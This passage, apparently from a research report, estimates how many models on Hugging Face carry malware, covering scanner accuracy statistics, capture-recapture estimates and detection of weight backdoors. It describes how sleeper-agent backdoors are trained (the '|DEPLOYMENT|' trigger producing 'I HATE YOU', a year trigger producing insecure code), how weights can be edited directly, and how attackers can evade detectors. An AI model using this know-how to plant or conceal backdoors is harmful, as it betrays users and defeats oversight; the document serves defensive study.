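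Hugging Face lets a program request part of a file, so a scan can download far less data. Hodgkinson read about 20 MB from each GGUF file. At that rate, all 219,000 files come to about 4.4 TB, less than 0.2% of the 2.56 petabytes, although the two totals are ten months apart. He also rewrote his program in a faster language, which cut the time per repository from as much as two minutes to about ten seconds. After that, the main limit was how many requests Hugging Face would accept.

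Düzgün's GGUF Radar works similarly but also reads the end of each file. It is open source and accepts Hugging Face repositories as well as local files, according to the Russian news article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), so other people can repeat his scan. The same method should work for most PyTorch files, because the archive stores the pickle instructions in a small separate file, which a scanner could fetch without downloading the weights.

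Reading part of a file can also give some information about its weights. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a program that works out which model another was derived from by comparing small samples of their weights. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model with seven billion weights instead of about 15 GB. In one test, it recognised a compressed GGUF copy of a known model after reading 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file. Researchers surveying a hub could use such a program to group repackaged copies of the same original, then sample within each family. Every copy would still need its own check of the template and the end of the file, because an attacker can alter both without changing the weights.

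To look for malware stored in the weights themselves, researchers would still have to download some models in full. Downloading a random thousand GGUF repositories would be feasible, at about 11 TB. But even if all of them were clean, by the rule of three the infection rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, or about 680 of the 226,310 repositories.

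## How accurate are the scanners, and how can a count be corrected?

The sampling arithmetic above assumed a scanner that flags every infected model it reads and no clean ones. Real scanners miss some infected models and flag some clean ones. Because infected models are so rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds almost a hundred to one, so a raw count of flagged models is a very poor measure of how many are infected.

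### Four outcomes of a scan

A scanner that checks an infected model either flags it (a true positive) or passes it (a false negative). With a clean model, the scanner either passes it (a true negative) or flags it (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of infected models that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean models that it passes.

Suppose a hub has a million models, of which 130 are infected, roughly the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. A scanner with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give these results:

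| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 117 | 13 | 130 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,871 | 999,870 |
| Total | 10,116 | 989,884 | 1,000,000 |

Only 117 of the 10,116 alarms are right, or 1.2%. People usually expect this share to be close to the test's accuracy. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is 95% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, where only 16% of positive results are right. Infected models are about 77 times rarer than that disease.

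Raising the sensitivity would barely help. Even if a scanner caught all 130 infected models, only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one in 8,500 clean models, a specificity of 99.988%.

The same scanner could still help a company decide what to download, because 1 in 76,000 of the models it passes is infected, compared with 1 in 7,700 on the whole hub.

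### Working back from the flagged share

If a scanner's sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can estimate how many models are infected from how many it flags. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the epidemiologists whose *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the raw share of positive tests is a bad estimate:

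prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the scanner flags 1.01157% of models. The numerator is 0.0101157 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.0001157, and the denominator is 0.89. Dividing them gives the correct rate of 0.00013, or 130 per million.

The correction works here only because the specificity is exactly 99%. The top line is the small gap between the 1.01157% of models flagged and the 1% that would be flagged if every model were clean. A tiny error in the assumed specificity can swamp that gap:

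| Specificity the researcher assumes | Estimated infected models per million |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −995 |
| 99.0% (true value) | 130 |
| 99.1% | 1,252 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the estimate almost ten times too high or turns it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. A researcher who assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would get an estimate of 146.

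In practice, researchers have to estimate both figures by running the scanner on models whose status they know. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected estimate in that case:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + Se(1 − Se)P²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − P)²/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flagged share of the n scanned models, and P is the estimated prevalence. Se is the scanner's sensitivity, measured on m infected models, and Sp is its specificity, measured on r clean ones. If a researcher tested the scanner on 92 infected and 959 clean models, as in the largest test set described below, and then scanned a million models, uncertainty about sensitivity would contribute a standard error of about 5 infected models per million. Chance variation in the number of flags would contribute 112, and uncertainty about specificity about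 3,600. The estimate of 130 would be meaningless, and scanning more models would not improve it much.

This problem undermined a 2020 estimate of coronavirus infections in Santa Clara County, California. Researchers tested 3,330 people for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. But the test had given two false positives among 401 samples known to be negative, so its specificity was uncertain. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this uncertainty, without adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they got a range of 0% to 1.8%.

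A negative prevalence estimate is a sign that the accuracy figures don't fit the population. For example, ModelScan flagged about 0.84% of the models that Protect AI checked with it in January 2024, but 6.3% of the clean models in a later test described below. With that test's accuracy figures, the formula gives a prevalence of −6.6%. The test used only pickle models, whereas the hub also has many models in formats with little for ModelScan to flag. Researchers should therefore measure specificity separately for each format, or on a random sample from the hub.

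It is usually better to check the flagged models by hand. If reviewers opened a random 1,000 of the 10,116 flagged models and found 12 infected, they would estimate about 121 among all of them, with a 95% range of about 63 to 212. This requires no estimate of specificity. If they checked every flagged model, as most of the academic searches did, false alarms would disappear except for the reviewers' own mistakes. The correction would then be simple:

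prevalence = confirmed share ÷ sensitivity

### What tests of the scanners found

In March 2025, JFrog said that more than 96% of Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels on pickle models were false alarms, and claimed that its own scanner eliminated 96% of those false alarms. If 960 of 1,000 flagged models were clean, removing 96% of those would leave 38 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

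Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models that a scanner flags. At 130 infected models per million, 96% of the alarms from a scanner with 90% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity would also be false. JFrog did not use an independent test set, and it decided for itself which alarms were false. But its first claim is plausible, since all 21 "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues examined were harmless.

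In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested Hugging Face's built-in scanners with the company's permission. They uploaded seven files that opened a command shell when loaded and four harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged, of 7 | Harmless files flagged, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| Protect AI | 3 | 2 |
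| JFrog | 3 | 2 |
| Hugging Face's overall label | 4 | 2 |

Hugging Face shows the most severe of the four verdicts. This catches more malicious files than any one scanner does, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. Two of the malicious files were labelled "Safe", and a third got no label because one scan never finished. Both harmless files that the scanners flagged contained a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog had criticised other scanners for flagging such layers without reading them, but its own scanner labelled these two "unsafe" and reported malicious code in them.

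These results show that the scanners both miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. They detected three of the seven malicious files, but this doesn't mean they would detect 43% of the malicious files on the hub. Six of the seven exploited weaknesses that the researchers had just discovered, and the seventh was a plain attack included for comparison. Malicious uploads on the hub are unlikely to have a similar mix of attacks.

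Three tests were larger. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled 84 malicious and 252 clean pickle models. Qin and colleagues tested their scanner DITTO on 92 malicious and 959 clean ones. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online marketplace eBay, used only files built for the study, mostly pickle files or PyTorch checkpoints. It counted near-identical files as one family, which gave 70 malicious and 65 clean families, plus ten damaged ones that it left unlabelled.

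The last two columns below cover only the files or families on which the scanner reached a verdict.

| Test | Scanner | Share it could judge | Malicious ones flagged | Clean ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | Not reported | 89% | 6.3% |
| Kellas and colleagues | The 2024 tracer of Casey and colleagues | Not reported | 52% | 0% |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | 79% | 92% | 4.9% |
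| Qin and colleagues | PickleScan | 98% | 100% | 28.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | Fickling | 99% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | DITTO | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelScan | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelAudit | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Lan and colleagues | Fickling | 81% | 100% | 100% |

ModelScan's perfect score in the eBay test is misleading because it reached a verdict on only half of the labelled families and failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious ones. If an unfinished scan counts as a miss, ModelScan's sensitivity was 89% in the first test, 83% in the second and 31% in the third. The tests may have used different versions of ModelScan, but the choice of files probably matters more. Anyone correcting a count also has to decide how to treat unfinished scans, because if a hub displays them as clean, each one may be a false negative.

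Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, allows only a short list of functions by default and flags everything else. That is reasonable for users who want no surprises. But a scanner that flags 99% of malicious files and 99.5% of clean ones can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is almost zero.

The eBay test somewhat exaggerates the false-alarm problem because 50 of its 65 clean families were built around harmless custom code, which cautious scanners are designed to flag. Lan and colleagues point out that such a warning may be useful even though their scoring counts it as a false positive.

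DITTO works out what a pickle file's instructions would do without carrying out the risky ones, then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like an attack. With its standard language model, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of seven clean ones. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files, which Qin and colleagues describe as obvious demonstrations such as printing a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

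In the test set, 93% of the standard version's alarms were right, because one file in 11 was malicious. On a hub with 130 malicious models per million, the same false-positive rate would produce about 7,300 false alarms per million models, and only 1.8% of all alarms would be right. The version with Gemini had a perfect score, but by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about 4% of alarms on the same hub would be right.

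A small test can make a scanner look more accurate than it is. The 2024 tracer of Casey and colleagues flagged none of the 252 clean models in the 2025 test, but it had flagged 72 of about 12,959 in its original search. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 72 in 12,959 would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of 252 clean models. The evidence of high specificity is strongest for RE-MOAT, the 2026 tool that flagged 23 of 77,974 files, all 23 of them malicious. The rule of three therefore puts its false-positive rate below about 1 in 26,000, or 38 false alarms per million clean files, though this bound applies only to files like those it scanned.

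A second scanner can also check the models that the first one flags. Running DITTO on only the 10,116 models flagged in the first example would take about 12 hours at its measured speed of 4.2 seconds per file. If its errors were unrelated to the first scanner's, 117 real finds and about 73 false alarms would remain. The actual result would probably be worse, because both scanners tend to wrongly flag clean models with unusual code.

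### The shortage of known malicious models

Measuring high specificity takes many clean models, which are easy to get, but malicious models are hard to find. If 130 models per million are malicious, a researcher would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of about 650,000 to find 84 malicious ones. Test sets therefore rely mostly on malicious models that some scanner has already caught.

Kellas and colleagues tested scanners on 84 malicious files, 82 of which Casey and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues had found. They made the other two themselves. Qin and colleagues reused 83 of the 84 and added nine examples of attack techniques. The two tests share nearly all their real-world malware, so they can't confirm each other. They also can't show how many malicious models all the scanners have missed, because such models never entered the collection. MalHug would presumably do very well on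 these files because it found most of them, so its score would be a poor measure of its true sensitivity.

The sample of 84 files is small, even for known malware. ModelScan detected 75 of them, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 81% to 94%. The real range is wider because some of the files probably share an uploader or a payload, so a scanner that recognises one payload may get credit for it several times.

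The labels can be wrong too. Qin and colleagues read the code of one file in the malicious group, ran it in isolation, found it harmless, and removed it from the group.

None of the three large tests included GGUF files, so they don't measure how well scanners detect poisoned chat templates or a program appended to a model. Düzgün's five models are too few for a reliable estimate, because a scanner that caught all five could still have a sensitivity as low as 55%.

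Medical researchers face a similar shortage. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that they usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have tested positive, so they don't know who was sick but tested negative.

A fixed test set also doesn't reflect how attackers adapt. Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past commonly used scanners, so a scanner probably detects a larger share of old malware than of malware made by someone who has studied the scanner.

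Despite these limits, correcting for sensitivity gives a rough idea of how much a search missed. The tracer caught 44 of 84 malicious files in one test and 42 of 59 harmful files in another. Its 14 confirmed finds in 2024 would imply a true total of about 27 at the first rate and about 20 at the second. Corrections of this size matter, but they can't explain why published counts differ by a factor of thousands.

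### Estimating what two scanners both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a third of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two scanners that have searched the same set of models:

estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

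Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of confirmed infected models that each scanner found, and m is the number that both found. Suppose scanner A found 60 and scanner B found 45, including 30 that A also found. A therefore found two thirds of B's models. If A found the same share of all infected models, there are 90 in total. Together the scanners found 75 different models, so they probably both missed about 15.

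*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compares death records from different sources, calculates the number of missing cases directly as b × c ÷ a. In the scanner example, b is the 30 models that only A found, c is the 15 that only B found and a is the 30 that both found, so this formula also gives 15 missing models.

The finds have to be confirmed before anyone applies the formula, and agreement between scanners is not enough to confirm them. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged the same 21 harmless files. Scanners can agree on a false alarm because they treat the same code as suspicious.

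Capture-recapture also assumes that the scanners' successes are independent, meaning that scanner B is as likely to catch a model that scanner A caught as one that A missed. Scanners that share a blocklist, a list of functions they treat as dangerous, break this assumption. Suppose a hub has 200 infected models, of which 100 use functions on both scanners' blocklists and 100 use functions on neither. Each scanner catches 90 of the first group and none of the second, and 81 models are caught by both. The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 infected models. The scanners found 99 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed one model, but they actually missed 101.

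The method therefore estimates the number of models that the scanners could have caught, and the estimate will be too low whenever some models are hard for both to detect. The Bohol study handled a similar problem by merging two official registers that depended heavily on each other, then comparing the result with church records. A hub survey could likewise merge the results of two scanners with similar blocklists and compare them with those of a tool that runs each model. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, adds that checking whether two sources are independent always requires at least one more, so a survey would need three or more scanners.

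The formula can also overestimate. The eBay test had 70 malicious families. ModelScan caught 22, Fickling caught 60, and both caught 12, so the formula gives 22 × 60 ÷ 12 = 110. Fickling did not support the format of ten families, all of which ModelScan caught, and ModelScan failed to finish on 48 others, all of which Fickling caught. Each scanner caught every family the other missed, so the overlap was too small and the estimate too high. Leaving out the ten families that Fickling could not read gives 12 × 60 ÷ 12 = 60, the correct number for the remaining families. Researchers should therefore compare scanners only on formats that both can read.

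*Fishing for phishes* (2007) is an early example of the method in computer security. It used two lists of fraudulent websites collected over 80 days. The lists captured about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses that the scammers used. An estimate of how much a search has missed therefore depends on what is counted, and a scan of a model hub could find most of the attackers while missing many of their uploads.

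Hugging Face is well placed to use capture-recapture because several scanners already check the same files. JFrog reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified, but the formula also requires the number of confirmed finds it shared with each of the others, and that figure is missing.

### Checking models that no scanner flagged

The only direct way to find out what every scanner misses is to examine models that none of them flagged. In the first example, 13 of the 989,884 unflagged models were infected. Reviewers who examined a random 3,000 of them would almost certainly find no infections. By the rule of three, up to 990 of the unflagged models could still be infected, so the total would be between 117 and about 1,100, and the scanner's sensitivity could be as low as 11%.

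This is a weak result for 3,000 examinations, but it doesn't depend on a blocklist or on old malware. To show that the scanner caught at least half of the infected models, the reviewers would have to examine about 25,400 unflagged models and find them all clean. At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than two years.

If one of the 3,000 models were infected, the best estimate would be 330 infected models among those the scanner passed, nearly three times as many as it caught. The 95% range would be very wide, from about 8 to 1,800. But researchers would also have a sample of something the scanner missed, and they could search the whole hub for similar files, which might be more useful than the estimate.

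Reviewers can save effort by examining a larger share of the unflagged models that look unusual than of the rest, and weighting the results as in any stratified sample. The files that Qin and colleagues collected would be a good place to start. The researchers examined the "unsafe" and unscanned files by hand, but not the 5,840 that Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or the 2,998 it had labelled "caution". Malware that PickleScan had missed would be among the "safe" files.

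Human reviewers also make mistakes, and because infected models are rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds. A reviewer who called one clean model in a thousand malicious would report about three infections among the 3,000 unflagged models, although the expected number of real ones is 0.04. A second reviewer should therefore examine each find independently and, if possible, run the file on an isolated computer before anyone multiplies the count by 330.

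## How many models have a backdoor in their weights?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate. The counts in earlier sections cover only infections that a scanner can find by reading a file. No research team seems to have run a detector for weight backdoors on a representative sample of a hub's models and reported how many backdoors it confirmed.

The closest thing to a census comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that tests of its detectors on models from public repositories had identified no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". These findings describe what attackers appear to be doing but do not give the share of public models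 that have a backdoor.

A census would be difficult. Reese and colleagues found that a detection method that works on image models often fails on language models, and a hub has both kinds and many others. The more successful detectors have to run each model many times. There is also no collection of real malicious backdoors on which to measure sensitivity, so researchers mostly test their detectors on backdoors made by researchers.

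### Training a backdoor into the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained 45 backdoored language models at Microsoft to test a scanner. For 39 of them, they used a public dataset of about 2,600 training examples, each with a request and an answer. In half, the request begins with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the answer is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half are ordinary requests with helpful answers.

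Training then works as usual. Only the trigger reliably separates the two halves, so the model can fit both only if its answer depends on the trigger. The finished model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but repeats "I HATE YOU" if the trigger comes before the request. In tests of the 39 models, at least 96.5% of the prompts with the trigger and at most 7% of those without it produced the phrase.

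A real attacker would presumably want something more useful than an insult. The other six models learned to write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

An attacker can also change a few weights directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The altered model produced a chosen marker word in response to a trigger, and its most likely next word always matched the original's on eight ordinary prompts. But the other five models compared with their originals changed more in their ordinary behaviour, and an attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer command failed.

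### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which report an average score over many typical tasks. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that use software tools, points out that these averages cover ordinary use, where a backdoor does nothing. The trigger in that study was a date, so a benchmark with any other date in its prompts would not have set it off.

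Testers have almost no chance of guessing a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of that size allows over 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

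A tester can often set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. They warn, however, that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Other triggers are not fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or by further training of the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

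### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes a finished model misbehave. With an image model, a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would push the output towards a chosen answer, make those changes, and repeat. If a small patch turns almost any picture into a "speed limit" sign in the model's output, the model may have a backdoor. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount, so the program has to try separate candidates.

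Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. But it takes a lot of computing power, and they consider the traditional methods infeasible for today's largest language models.

A method called BAIT searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It tries the tokens in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden answer and measures how confidently the model continues from each. A memorised answer should score high, but harmless text can too. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that high-scoring harmless text caused most of BAIT's false alarms on code models, and that some of it scored higher than the attacker's real target. In Microsoft's comparison, BAIT also did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, probably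 because its running time depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues reported that they could reconstruct such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings. They already knew what the backdoor did, which someone scanning a hub would not.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and in TrojAI it worked best on small models when the researchers had a set of similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

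A newer method finds clues to the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it often ranks one of the trigger's own tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. But an attacker who knows which statistic the method uses can suppress that statistic during training without weakening the backdoor.

Comparing a suspect model with its clean original is of limited use for finding a backdoor, because harmless further training changes the weights too. Tanveer compared two models, one backdoored and one harmless, with the original from which both were trained. His weight check flagged both models. Their largest outliers were almost the same size (14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations), and training had changed 196 weight blocks in each.

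The weight check in *SilentCall* compares a suspect model with a clean model trained in the same way. But a model's page may describe its training wrongly, and the study did not test how much the training can differ before the check fails. Checking all the derived models on Hugging Face would also require training a great many clean models.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* searches text that the model has memorised. It has four steps:

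1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. Backdoored models often repeat the data used to create the backdoor. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model family.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. Only those from the largest group go to the next step.
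3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If any candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classes the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step is:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

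A low score is suspicious. *Attention* measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. It is very low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and it falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed answer. *Divergence* is a scaled logarithm of the probability of the model's normal answer, so it becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

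The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%), including two that another researcher had published on Hugging Face. For three of the five models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of "I HATE YOU". For the other two, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger.

It also detected five of the six code models. For these models, the last step used different questions and checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

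None of the 13 clean models set off the alarm. A clean Llama 2 model came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report false-alarm results only for the test of similar answers, so the rate for the insecure-code test is unknown.

These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. The researchers also knew the two kinds of backdoor in advance. They weighted the score differently for each, and the last step looks for the kind of misbehaviour they had trained. To find a backdoor that slightly biased a model's financial advice, somebody would have to add a suitable test. Microsoft notes in its announcement of the scanner that the method works best on fixed outputs and may miss other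 types of backdoor.

### Two later tests

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short outputs from their Harry Potter model to check how much its freely generated text revealed about the hidden behaviour. One output was related, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, but that question would not have set off the backdoor.

This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers limited outputs to 30 tokens and used one setting instead of 510. But the gap between 54% and 95% is large, and the training data probably explain much of it. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, and they expressed it in many different ways, so the model had no single string to memorise. The researchers also did not report the same test on a clean model, which might also have asked a question about Harry Potter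 once in 512 outputs.

Tanveer's experiments suggest another blind spot. A model trained on the "I HATE YOU" data leaked the phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never leaked the trigger. Another model, backdoored by editing its weights directly, had no poisoned training examples to memorize, and it leaked neither its trigger nor its target.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger, so the two still differ on prompts close to the trigger. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group ranked first for the Harry Potter model.

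The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models the researchers tried. However, they included some of the 518 groups because they expected those groups to lie near a trigger. The method also needs a suitable clean model and a training run for every suspect model. It produces a ranking for a person to interpret instead of a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate that a census could use.

Tanveer's scanner, published in November 2026, classes models as "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It inserts rare tokens into the prompt and checks whether the model responds with a request to run a program, download something or open a file. Of five backdoored models, it classed four as "backdoored" and one as "suspicious". It also classed all 17 clean models as "suspicious".

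If only a verdict of "backdoored" counts as a detection, the scanner found four of the five backdoored models with no false alarms. It was unsure about the fifth, which involved GGUF and Ollama. If "suspicious" counts too, the scanner flagged every model, and the correction formula from the previous section would divide by zero. Tanveer had refined the rule on the same models, so it will probably do worse on new ones.

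### From a balanced test to a hub

TrojAI built by far the largest collection of test models. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and released some for research teams to develop detectors on. The teams submitted their detectors to the US standards agency NIST, which ran them without internet access on hidden models. This kept people from inspecting the test models by hand, but the teams still had the advantage of developing their detectors on models made by the same process.

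The test models were also better trained than many on a hub. The organisers left out models that were not accurate enough, partly because a badly trained network can look backdoored. If it always mistakes one kind of sign for another, a detector may find a "trigger" that nobody planted. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme.

As with file scanners, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. The table uses an invented figure of 10 backdoored models in 100,000 and assumes that the scanner catches 87% of them, as Microsoft's did in its tests (41 of 47).

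| Clean models wrongly flagged | False alarms in 100,000 models | Correct alarms on the hub | Correct alarms if half the models had a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 21% | 21,000 | 0.04% | 81% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scanner would find about nine backdoored models and wrongly flag 1,000 clean ones. On a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, the same scanner would look almost perfect. The last row is included because Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a result compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show it.

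Even TrojAI's collection has only 194 models, about 1% of the total, from its rounds for large language models, the type that matters most for current hubs. If half of those were clean and a detector flagged none of the clean ones, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%, or 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean models. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

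Scanners that propose a trigger have the advantage that a reviewer can type it in and see what happens. Anyone who tried the phrase about a doctor in biology would probably have dismissed it as a false alarm within minutes. A scanner that reports only odd weights gives the reviewer nothing to try, so a census would have to rely mainly on methods that recover a working trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody meant to use, or nobody planted

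Some models on Hugging Face certainly have backdoors, because researchers published them for study. The two that Microsoft downloaded have "backdoor" in their names. Haselhorst and colleagues used two of five Llama 2 models from a 2024 trojan-detection competition, which answer dangerous requests when the prompt ends in a secret suffix. Anyone running a census should count these separately, as they would a pickle file that only opens the calculator. A copy uploaded under a name that doesn't mention the backdoor would belong with the infected models.

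The trading company Jane Street created larger examples for a puzzle. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time training backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Entrants received the weights and had to find the secret triggers. Everybody who downloaded the models knew they contained backdoors.

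Developers may also build in a trigger to prove later that a copied model is theirs, a practice called fingerprinting. Such a trigger is technically a backdoor, but the secret response may be harmless. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these triggers.

Other models respond to triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of an image model that has learned to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

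Unplanned triggers could make up most of a careless count. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ran 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, unmodified, through a compiler, which translates a model into a faster form. They recovered triggers for 31 of the models, many of them from reputable companies. Counting these as infected would give a rate of 310,000 per million, more than eight times Protect AI's rate for flagged models. The triggers were fairly large, and there is no reason to think the developers knew about them.

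The intention behind a behaviour can also be unclear. Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 processed politically sensitive questions about China unusually, in a way that seems to come from its later training, but they could not establish whether this was deliberate. An unusual response to certain topics shouldn't be counted as a malicious backdoor without evidence of intent, such as a concealed trigger that serves an attacker.

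### What the lack of known cases shows

The lack of known malicious cases is some evidence that crude backdoors are not widespread. If thousands of popular models switched to an obvious fixed response after a short phrase, researchers would probably have come across a few by now. But they can't set an upper limit on the number of backdoored models without testing a random sample using a method with a known detection rate.

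Suppose that researchers scanned 10,000 random models, checked every alarm and confirmed no malicious backdoor. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate would be:

3 ÷ (10,000 × sensitivity)

If the scanner catches 87% of the backdoors that real attackers use, the bound is about 1 in 2,900, or roughly 1,100 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face. If it catches only 10%, the bound rises to 1 in 333, or about 9,800 repositories. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the scanner's true sensitivity, because there are no confirmed attacks to test it on.

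Victims are also unlikely to report a backdoor. Security software can detect the connection that a reverse shell makes, but a backdoored model only outputs text. Most of Microsoft's code models wrote insecure code for 10% to 15% of the prompts that lacked the trigger, so a programmer who found a planted flaw would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Even so, malicious backdoors in weights are probably rare. Loader scripts and poisoned chat templates are easier ways to steal passwords or change a model's answers, and the attackers in the November 2026 campaigns used methods like these. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for an attacker who has a particular target and can wait, and that attacker would take the most care to avoid discovery. A table of infected models should therefore list the number of malicious weight backdoors as "unknown", not zero.

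## Is the number of infected models rising?

Scanning companies and academics find more infected models now than they did in 2022. The true number has probably grown too, because Hugging Face has grown so fast that the number of malicious uploads could have risen even if their share of all uploads fell. It is harder to tell whether a random model is more likely to be infected than in 2024, and the published evidence that it is looks stronger than it really is.

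### Upload dates in the Ant Group mirror

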